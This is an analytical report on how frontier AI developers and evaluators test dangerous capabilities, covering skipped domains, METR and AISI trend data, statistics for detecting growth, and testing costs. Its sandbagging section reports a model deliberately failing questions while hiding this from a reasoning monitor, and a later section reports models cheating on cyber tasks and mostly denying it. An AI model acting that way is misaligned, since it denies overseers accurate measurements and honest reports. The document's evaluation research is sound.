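When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in 2024, its Safety Advisory Group recommended rating it borderline medium for persuasion and low for every other category. The highest-rated category set the overall rating, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model. Later models also reached medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). If OpenAI had dropped the lowest-rated categories first, it would have dropped persuasion last.

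OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where media came from. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. These measures can reduce harm, but they don't measure how persuasive a model is.

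Legal duties led OpenAI to address harmful manipulation again. In May 2026, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's law and the European Code, which lists harmful manipulation as a risk. Under the framework, a risk is severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, a far lower threshold than the company sets for itself.

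The document describes three tiers of ability each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This looks limited, since the Code requires signatories to test for all four of its risks. However, the document is only a public summary, and the AI Office may have received more detail.

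By September, OpenAI's published capability tests still left out persuasion. The assessment for GPT-6 Astra covers the three tracked domains but has no persuasion test. OpenAI did check whether Astra encourages teenagers to depend on it emotionally, and found that it performed better than its predecessor. That check measures how the model behaves with ordinary safeguards, whereas a persuasion test would measure what it could do for someone running an influence campaign.

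There is a reasonable case for monitoring, because an influence campaign takes time and many messages, which gives a company a chance to spot it and react. Laboratory tests also cannot show whether a campaign would find an audience. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, and it would learn that a model had become more manipulative only after people had started using it.

Other developers kept some tests. For xAI's Grok 4, a late-2025 review by the Future of Life Institute lists MakeMeSay, an OpenAI test in which a model tries to manipulate its conversation partner into saying a secret word. Anthropic checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to push users towards particular views, which measures the model's tendencies more than its skill.

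### What experiments on persuasion found

Academic researchers have meanwhile run much larger studies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, in three experiments covering 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

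This makes the story of Heron's sales training more believable. If special training matters more than size, a model's general scores could stay almost the same while it became much better at changing minds. But the researchers were trying to make their models persuasive, so the study doesn't show how often a developer would make a model more persuasive by accident.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. The much larger UK study found only a small benefit from personal details, so a developer that built its test around personalised arguments might be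 measuring a minor factor in persuasion.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

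These experiments show that persuasion can be measured, at least in conversation, and that the effects are large enough to be worth tracking. They don't show that AI can swing an election, because the participants had agreed to take part, while a real campaign would first have to get people's attention. They also don't resolve OpenAI's objection about severity, because that depends on what counts as severe, and a standard based on deaths and dollars has no obvious way to count a manipulated election.

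### Nuclear weapons and secrecy

Much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting, and it also pointed to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. It does test whether its models refuse to help with weapons, but those tests don't show what a model could do for someone who got past that safeguard.

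These reasons apply less well to radiological weapons. A device that scatters radioactive material doesn't need the secret design of a nuclear bomb. OpenAI prioritizes nuclear research because nuclear weapons would probably do much more harm, and says this work also informs its thinking about radiological weapons. It is therefore using nuclear risk, which it can't fully study, as a guide to radiological risk, which it might be able to study better.

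The legal framework changed little. OpenAI lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single risk, as the Code does, but it describes the upper tiers mainly in terms of biological and chemical threats, so it is hard to tell what nuclear ability would move a model up a tier. OpenAI says it will continue to develop its nuclear and radiological threat models and consult national security officials about how to assess them.

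Specialists asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and judged its answers, according to the Future of Life Institute. The scored multiple-choice questions covered only biology and chemistry, so they produced no nuclear score to compare with the next model's.

In 2024 Anthropic began assessing its models with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads. In August 2025 the two announced a filter that could tell worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. This kind of partnership gives a company access to people with classified knowledge. But outsiders learn how well the filter works and very little about what the model can do, so they still can't estimate how far the model is from the capability threshold.

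### Biology tests as a proxy for chemistry

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons as one category and uses biology tests to decide when a model reaches either threshold. It gives biology priority because a biological attack could do more harm. In its September report on GPT-6 Astra, all ten tests under the heading "Biological and Chemical" are about biology, including two that it is retiring.

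Skipping chemistry tests probably makes little difference for the High threshold now. OpenAI already treats its strongest models as High across the whole biological and chemical category because of their biology capabilities, and its safeguards also cover chemical threats. A chemistry test that showed High ability would not change the classification or the safeguards, so supporters of concentrating tests could reasonably skip it.

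The proxy is weaker for the Critical level, which covers help in creating new threats. OpenAI's four current tests for that level all require a model to predict how viruses or proteins behave. A model could do badly on all four and still be good at designing toxic chemicals.

Test results can diverge even within biology. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on a virology troubleshooting test, but it scored 61.6% on another of SecureBio's biology tests, down from its predecessor's 67.6%. If results in one part of biology don't reliably predict results in another, developers should be cautious about using them to predict results in chemistry.

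The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations, internal or external, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has joint thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but these don't guarantee a separate chemistry test.

Google and xAI both used chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice set. OpenAI has used WMDP questions to study whether a model can hide its abilities. Astra answered 84.8% of them correctly under normal conditions, which suggests that the set is becoming too easy to separate strong models. Adding the chemistry questions would take little effort, but a high score would mostly confirm that the developer needed a harder test.

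### A research category that did get tested

*Sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, is one of OpenAI's research categories. The company tested for it anyway and found that Astra can underperform undetected, a sharp change from the previous model.

OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to get WMDP questions wrong on purpose. Both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told them to avoid detection as well, while an automated monitor read the reasoning each model wrote before answering. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

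The UK's AI Security Institute found a related change when it told the models to follow a rule about their written reasoning. Astra complied in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute had limited time and didn't test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

These results are the best example in this group of useful testing outside a company's main list. OpenAI had no capability threshold for sandbagging, so testers would have had no reason to look for it under a rule of testing only near thresholds. The finding also affects every tracked domain, because a model that can hide its ability could appear further below any threshold than it is.

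### Counting questions in public benchmarks

The August 2025 study *Bench-2-CoP*, led by Prandi, looked for untested areas across the industry. The researchers reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They chose five of those benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions, for a total of 194,955 questions.

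The researchers then sorted the questions using the European Code's list of 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do). Human experts and three AI models labelled the same sample of 597 questions. The researchers chose the model that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label all the questions. Its agreement score was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

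Three capabilities had no questions at all:

- evading human oversight;
- self-replication, self-improvement or modifying its own implementation;
- automated AI research and development.

Autonomy had five questions, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had 17, and offensive cyber ability had 31. Even harmful manipulation, which looked well covered overall, had only 642 questions that tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive, about 0.4% of the questions the study counted towards that risk.

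The study is good evidence that these six benchmarks can't support a claim to have assessed every risk in the Code, but much weaker evidence about what developers actually test. The researchers left out programming benchmarks, although these are relevant to both hacking and AI research. They also left out confidential work by outside evaluators and SecureBio's tests, even though their own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio's tests.

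The four tests that OpenAI used for the High biology threshold in September 2026 contain 646 questions, 38 times as many as the study found for all four kinds of weapon. OpenAI's report also includes five tests of AI research ability and several of evading monitors, which cover two of the three categories the study found empty. The study is a year older than that report, so some of the gap may have closed.

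The zeros are also less certain than they look. If 500 of the 194,955 questions had tested for self-replication, the experts' sample would have contained only one or two of them. The agreement scores therefore mostly reflect common categories such as hallucination, and are weak evidence of whether the AI judge could recognise rare ones. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to explain, which is probably right for these six benchmarks, most of which test general knowledge and reasoning.

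The count also includes many loosely related questions, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They found 9,502 questions about handling images, sound and other media, but most only describe a picture in words. Hundreds of the questions they counted under misalignment come from philosophy exams and test whether a model knows ethical theories. A developer could improve its coverage by adding thousands of questions like these without learning anything about how dangerous its model is.

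### Why these cases say little against concentration

A fair evaluation of concentrating tests near capability thresholds would need a domain that a developer stopped testing because its models were far below the threshold, and a later measurement showing whether that gap had closed. None of the four domains in the table below fits that description well.

| Domain | OpenAI's main reason | Did distance from a threshold matter? |
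|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Doesn't meet its definition of severe harm | No, it had the highest rating |
| Nuclear weapons | Requires classified information | Partly, because of the physical barriers |
| Radiological weapons | Less severe than nuclear weapons | Not clearly |
| Chemical weapons | Less severe than biological weapons | No |

Nuclear weapons come closest, but no public series of results shows whether the margin has changed. The academic experiments on persuasion measured different models in different ways, so they can't show how the persuasiveness of OpenAI's models changed after the company stopped testing it. The lack of a known disaster doesn't show that the omissions were safe either, since influence campaigns are hard to trace and a nuclear attack would be extremely rare with or without AI.

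Baseline coverage would not have prevented most of these gaps either. It guarantees a test in every listed domain, but OpenAI took persuasion and nuclear weapons off its list. The European Code put both back, but still allowed a company to have no published tiers for manipulation and to assess weapons mainly through biology. To close those gaps, a regulator would have to require a separate result for each kind of harm and a public explanation whenever a company removes one from its list.

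## What repeated measurement in every domain adds to forecasts

Since OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tests in 2025, the public has had no record for judging how fast its models are improving at it. Supporters of baseline coverage count this as a loss even if every untested model was harmless. A single test result shows how far a model is from a capability threshold at the time of the test. To forecast when a model will cross the threshold, a developer also needs to know how fast that gap is shrinking, which requires comparable results from several models.

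Suppose two of Heron's domains both score 70 points, with the threshold at 100. A year ago one scored 64 and the other 46, so their scores have risen by 0.5 and 2 points a month. At those rates, the slower domain will reach the threshold in five years and the faster one in 15 months. A developer that needs a year to build strong safeguards should start work on the faster domain almost at once. If it had only the latest scores, it would have no reason to treat the two differently.

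A developer that keeps its old models can fill gaps in the record later, but outside evaluators often can't. When METR (2026) revised its main set of tasks in January, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer public, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the test software. METR has results for o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 because it ran the new tasks on them before OpenAI retired them.

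### METR's measure of task length

Most benchmarks can't show long-run growth because they are too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's solution, which rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR has people attempt most of the tasks and estimates the time for the rest. It then runs a model on every task, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is 50%, so it measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works.

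On the original 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The January 2026 revision removed 15 tasks and added 73. On the new set, the time horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for a 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% confidence interval 170 to 729 minutes).

The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. Most of the models were the same in both estimates. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which lowered its estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones.

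The growth rate is still more reliable than the time horizons. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But if the people METR timed were consistently much faster or slower than typical experts, every time horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3. Such an error largely cancels out of the growth rate, because it affects old and new models alike, but it would still shift forecasts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, the predicted date for reaching a given task length would be about five months too early or too late.

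A tenfold increase in task length may also not always reflect the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that treats them as equal gains could be badly wrong.

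### The UK government's series

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers more domains than METR. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 models. The report applies METR's method to hacking and finds that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called this doubling time an upper bound, so growth could have been faster.

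In the other domains, AISI reports scores rather than doubling times. On its open-ended biology questions, models scored about 40% below experts with PhDs in 2022 and about 60% above them in 2025. On 11 simplified tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025.

AISI doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell which releases are missing or connect a jump to a change in training. It also tested later versions of some older models but plotted them at the original release dates. If the later versions were better, early models look stronger than they were and growth looks slower. AISI acknowledges this problem and warns that the report is not a forecast.

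The estimated doubling time in the cyber series soon fell. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had dropped from eight months to 4.7 by February 2026, which implies almost sixfold growth a year instead of almost threefold. The newer estimate covers the period since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared, while the Trends Report's chart starts in early 2023. The choice of start date can therefore affect the estimate as much as the data do. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, and METR's software results for a similar period give 4.2 months.

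Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off break or the start of an even faster trend.

Forecasters who used METR's series also underestimated the pace of progress. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, already a little above the long-run trend. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours. In both cases, the trends gave the right direction but too slow a pace, which made danger look further away than it was. A developer should therefore plan for the early end of a forecast's range.

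### Domains with no trend to extend

| Domain | Best public series | Growth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | AISI's task lengths | Doubling every 4.7 months from late 2024, then faster | Very few long tasks |
| Automated AI research | METR's task lengths | Doubling every 131 days since 2023 | Most tasks have answers a computer can check |
| Chemical and biological weapons | AISI's scores against experts | Biology: from 40% below to 60% above, 2022 to 2025 | Measures knowledge and advice more than weapons ability |
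| Loss of control | AISI's self-replication tasks | From under 5% to over 60%, 2023 to 2025 | Much simpler than the real world |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Unknown | AISI has compared persuasion with model size, not over time |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Unknown | Much of the relevant knowledge is classified |

The growth rates in the first two rows may not apply to the last two. METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains, though from very different starting levels, but these were mostly domains such as mathematics and programming. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had recently sped up on three measures, all centred on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained models in both, and this training is easier because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to check whether a model has changed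 a voter's mind. Manipulation could be improving more slowly than hacking, or faster if developers train models to sell products, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

Even in automated research, METR's tasks cover only part of the job. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks in a year. These two grades show improvement but not how fast it is happening, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

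Repeated measurement matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether progress has doubled in speed. Testing only the newest model, however thoroughly, can't show whether that has happened. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already met it, based on METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed. They disagree partly about how fast progress was before, and more and better measurements from 2024 would have narrowed that disagreement.

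### What breaks a series

A test saturates when models succeed at nearly everything in it. AISI had only six hacking tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the results could not show how much longer a task the model could manage. METR's estimate of the task length Opus 4.6 could manage had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

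Longer tasks help make estimates more precise, but evaluators struggle to time people on them. METR's January revision increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which roughly halved the gap between its estimate for Opus 4.5 and the top of the interval. METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

With so few long tasks, small changes in a model's training can also look like large gains in ability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for recent models, so solving one or two more would noticeably raise the time horizon. Many of these tasks were hacking puzzles and machine learning problems, which developers have commercial reasons to train on. If they do, the measured time horizon could rise faster than the model's ability at other kinds of tasks.

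Better tools cause a different problem, because they can raise a model's score when the model itself hasn't changed. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around one model, and the model's success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On Heron's scale, a 10-point gain from better tools would look like five months of growth.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and gives the model only simple tools. This makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. In its simulated company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably keep improving with more. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs the larger token budget and the best tools. To track a trend as well, the developer has to run the test again under the same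 conditions as earlier tests.

Models' behaviour can distort a series of test results in either direction. Cheating, for example, raises scores. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models AISI checked had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. METR looks for cheating with automated searches and human reviewers, then rescores the affected attempts.

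Models that recognise a test may instead do worse on purpose. For the Trends Report, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about deliberately failing, although a few recognised the test and acted differently. That search came before evidence that GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate failures from OpenAI's monitors when told to. A constant amount of cheating or underperformance would have little effect on the measured growth rate. But if each new model is better at hiding what it can do, the measurements could level off while the danger grows.

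### Linking an old test to a new one

An evaluator can replace a worn-out test without starting the series again, provided that the old and new tests share some tasks. Suppose Heron's developer has a test made up of tasks with a difficulty of 3, on the scale used earlier for general ability scores. On that scale, a model solves half of the tasks that match its ability and 27% of those one point harder. The developer keeps some of the old tasks and adds harder ones:

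1. Heron solves 50% of the shared tasks, so its ability is 3.
2. Heron solves 27% of the new tasks, so their difficulty is 4.
3. Heron's successor solves 50% of the new tasks, so its ability is 4.

The developer can now say that ability rose from 3 to 4, even if the successor never attempts the shared tasks. Comparing raw scores on the old and new tests would have suggested no progress, because each model solved half the tasks on its test.

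The method fails if the developer introduces the new test too late. If Heron solved every shared task, its ability could be 7 or 12, and the developer couldn't work out how hard the new tasks were. The developer therefore has to introduce the new test while its current model still fails a good part of the old one. Leaked tasks would also distort the link between the two tests.

Another check is to run the same models on both versions, as METR did in January 2026 when it changed its test software and tasks. On the old tasks, the new software lowered GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. The intervals overlapped heavily, and METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the revision. METR had not re-measured the three oldest models, so it joined their old results to the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed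 at about 196 days.

### How many measurements a growth rate needs

Suppose Heron's score in one domain rises steadily by 2 points a month, and each measurement has a typical error of 4 points. The developer wants to estimate the growth rate over a year.

If each test has a standard error of 4 points, the difference between a test at the start of the year and one at the end has a standard error of 4 × √2 = 5.7 points. Dividing by 12 months gives a standard error of 0.47 points a month for the trend. Testing every quarter, five times in all, lowers this to 4 ÷ √90 = 0.42. (The 90 is the sum of the squares of each test's distance in months from the middle of the year: 36 + 9 + 0 + 9 + 36.) The three extra tests reduce the error by only about a tenth because results near the middle of a period add little information about the trend. Two tests taken two years apart would reduce it much more,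 to 0.24.

Even five measurements in one year give an imprecise forecast. If the domain ends the year at 84 points, it is 16 points below the threshold and would reach it in eight months at 2 points a month. But the 95% range for the growth rate is about 1.2 to 2.8 points a month, so the domain could take about six to 14 months to reach the threshold. With two measurements, the range is about five to 15 months. Error in the latest score would widen both ranges.

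Detecting a change in growth is harder still. Suppose growth doubles from 2 to 4 points a month halfway through the year. With five quarterly measurements, the simplest approach is to compare the estimated growth in each half. The mid-year score ends one half and starts the other, so its error is doubled in the difference. The standard error of the difference is 4 × √(1 + 4 + 1) ÷ 6 = 1.63 points a month. The true difference of 2 is only 1.2 standard errors, so the developer would detect the doubling less than a quarter of the time at the usual 95% standard.

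Epoch AI ran into the same limit on one benchmark, where it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models arrived. It warned that this left little power to detect a break in the trend.

The developer could test more often or more precisely. Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks, so three precise measurements use roughly as many tasks as 12 ordinary ones.

| Measurements in the year | Error of each | Difference, in standard errors | Chance of detecting the doubling |
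|---|---|---|---|
| Five, quarterly | 4 points | 1.2 | 23% |
| 13, monthly | 4 points | 1.7 | 40% |
| Three, at months 0, 6 and 12 | 2 points | 2.4 | 69% |

The three precise measurements do best, although they use slightly fewer tasks than the monthly ones. The comparison slightly favors them because the change happens to fall on a test date. It also assumes that more tasks reduce the error, but they don't reduce errors caused by a mistake in the test software or a model that cheats.

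The trend argument therefore supports measuring every listed domain, including those that show little risk so far, but gives little reason to measure each one at every release. A developer that releases a model every two months would learn more about growth from two large, carefully controlled measurements a year than from six quick ones. The developer should fix the dates in advance, because if it measures only after an impressive result, it will mistake lucky scores for growth. Frequent light tests are still useful for catching sudden jumps, which no trend can predict, but running them at every release doesn't guarantee a usable forecast.

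## What baseline and expert tests cost

Running a light test at every release costs far less than writing it, checking its results and replacing it when it becomes too easy for models. The figures for automated tests in the table come from *EarlyEval* (2026), *EarthVerse* (2026) and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, and the price of the trial comes from METR (2026). Developers rarely publish what they pay for expert red-teaming or outside assessments, so the table gives the time those take instead.

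| Exercise | Date | Price or effort | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal | September 2026 | Over $2,200 on the most expensive of three models | Use of the model |
| One pass of an earth-science benchmark | August 2026 | $43 to $3,272, depending on the model | Use of the model at list prices |
| One attempt at a hacking task | Models up to November 2025 | About $10 on average, under $60 at most | Use of the model, up to 50 million tokens |
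| Close expert examination near a threshold | 2025 | A few days to a couple of weeks | Automated and manual tests, analysis and expert review |
| Human uplift trial in biology | Summer 2025 | $1.9 million, and four people for over a year | Design, ethics approval, recruitment and eight weeks of laboratory work |
| SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra | October to November 2026 | 15 weekdays | Testing, preliminary findings and a final report |

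### Building a test costs more than running it

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 71 hacking tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute, with five attempts at each. Those 355 attempts would cost $3,550 at $10 each, and $21,300 even at $60 each. A newer model need not cost more per attempt. GPT-6 Astra averaged $6.24 and 19 minutes a task on a general test suite, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. At that speed, 355 attempts would take almost five days if run one after another, but a developer can run many at once.

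Building a test is much more expensive. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, cost $0.4 million. It estimates that LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, cost $2.9 million, more than the cost of the trial in which 153 people spent a summer in a laboratory. In early 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was offering $0.2 million to $5 million per project for harder tests and related research, over six months to two years.

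When a test costs much more to build than to run, how long it stays useful matters more than the cost of each run. Suppose a developer builds a test for $400,000 and spends $4,000 each time it runs it. If the test stays useful for four releases, it costs $104,000 per release. If the test is too easy for the next model, its single use costs $404,000. METR observes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months.

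Developers can share the cost of baseline tests by using public ones, and small companies could not afford a baseline otherwise. But public questions can leak into training data, and keeping a test private to avoid this leaves fewer developers to share its cost.

Replacement tests can also cost more to run. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that on September 1, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 a task at its highest setting on a general index, where its best score was 66. On a newer version, its best score was 50, and Artificial Analysis lists even the model's cheapest setting at $4.47 a task.

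Harder tasks also need longer attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models make better use of large token budgets, so a small budget increasingly understates what the best models can do. In AISI's hacking tests, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

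*EarlyEval* proposes saving money by predicting how an attempt will end and stopping it early. That may work well for ordinary software testing. In a test for dangerous capabilities, it could cut off the late successes that matter most, unless the developer lets some attempts finish to check the predictions.

### What $1.9 million bought

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial behind the largest figure in the table. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

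Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on some steps. In cell culture, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So even this trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate.

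METR reports that the trial's result still surprised most domain experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The expensive trial corrected an alarming impression from a lighter test, in which OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Computer-based human trials are cheaper than laboratory trials but may not give the same answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and found that AI helped them substantially. Planning an experiment and keeping cells alive require different skills, so a developer worried about laboratory work can't rely on computer-based trials alone.

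Most of a laboratory trial's cost is fixed, and METR thinks adding another AI model for participants to use is straightforward. It therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to validate the light tests, instead of one for every release. Companies launched four new frontier models during the 2025 trial, so a result for one release would soon have described an old model. METR limits its proposal to releases that a company can meaningfully reverse. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded.

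### Who is available before a release

METR considers a lack of talent a bigger obstacle to running more trials than a lack of money, and it particularly needs people who can organise trials. There is no good public count of qualified evaluators, but the main organisations are small. METR had about 35 staff in mid-2026, roughly as many as the European AI Office's evaluation unit.

Demand for outside AI evaluations is growing quickly. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but also that there are doubts about the field's science and independence. California and dozens of countries want to make such audits mandatory (News From The States, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

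As a rough estimate, a developer would need 1,920 expert-days a year if it assigned four outside experts to each of six domains for 20 business days, the minimum suggested in the European Code, at each of four releases a year. At 250 working days a year, that is almost eight full-time specialists. Six such developers would need 46 specialists across six different fields, which is more than METR's entire staff.

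Most evaluators get less time than the Code suggests. METR finds that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra after 15 weekdays, on a Friday, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. OpenAI would have had one full working day to respond to a serious finding that appeared only in the final report.

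Evaluators also need suitable access. When outside testers tried Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked some of their questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The testers could count each refusal as a failure or let an older model answer instead. On Humanity's Last Exam, which cost about $2,200 to run, the older model took over on 9% of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A light test of biology or hacking would trigger these safeguards more often, so outsiders with ordinary paid access may learn more about the filters than about the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that, for now, better access depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

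### A virologist cannot run the cyber test

In practice, experts can't simply switch domains. A virologist with a free fortnight can't use it to attack a hardened browser. The Code requires evaluation teams to know the domain they are testing, so cancelling a nuclear specialist's visit doesn't reduce the biology team's workload. People who argue that baseline testing displaces deeper work usually treat experts as interchangeable. The Heron example relied on the same assumption, since it let the developer exchange two deep tests for five brief sessions.

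Some people can work across domains, though, including the engineers who run the test software, the statisticians who analyse the results and the staff who organise trials. A security researcher may also be able to help test automated AI research, because both fields involve programming. If trial organisers are the scarcest of these staff, as METR's experience suggests, a nuclear test could still delay a biology test by keeping them busy.

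Developers can also move money between domains, but slowly. When planning next year's budget, a developer could hire another virologist instead of a nuclear specialist, but three weeks before a release it mostly has to use the people it has. The displacement argument is therefore fairly weak for a single release and stronger for a yearly budget.

### Costs that don't appear on the invoice

A deep test has no standard price, so the estimates below assume that an expert costs $2,000 a day, or $500,000 a year. Four experts working for the Code's 20 business days would cost $160,000.

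False alarms from light tests can cost more than the tests themselves. Suppose a developer makes four releases a year and, for each one, runs one light test in each of four domains far from their thresholds. At $5,000 each, those 16 tests cost $80,000 a year. If 5% of them wrongly trigger a deep test, the developer should expect 0.8 unnecessary deep tests a year. At $160,000 each, that adds $128,000.

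Somebody also has to check the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that AI agents often run into bugs in a benchmark or in the software around it, so a person may have to read the records before trusting a low score. If an expert needs five days per test, the checking costs $10,000, twice as much as the computing.

The cost of handling dangerous information is harder to estimate. The developer has to secure the low-refusal version of the model that testers use. The biology trial gave novices access to models with their safety classifiers switched off, but only on the study's own laptops and during its sessions. Each new domain adds a set of hazardous questions and answers to protect, and nuclear testing also requires security clearances. Concentrating tests near thresholds limits the number of these sets, but experts still have to handle the most sensitive material in the domains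 that remain.

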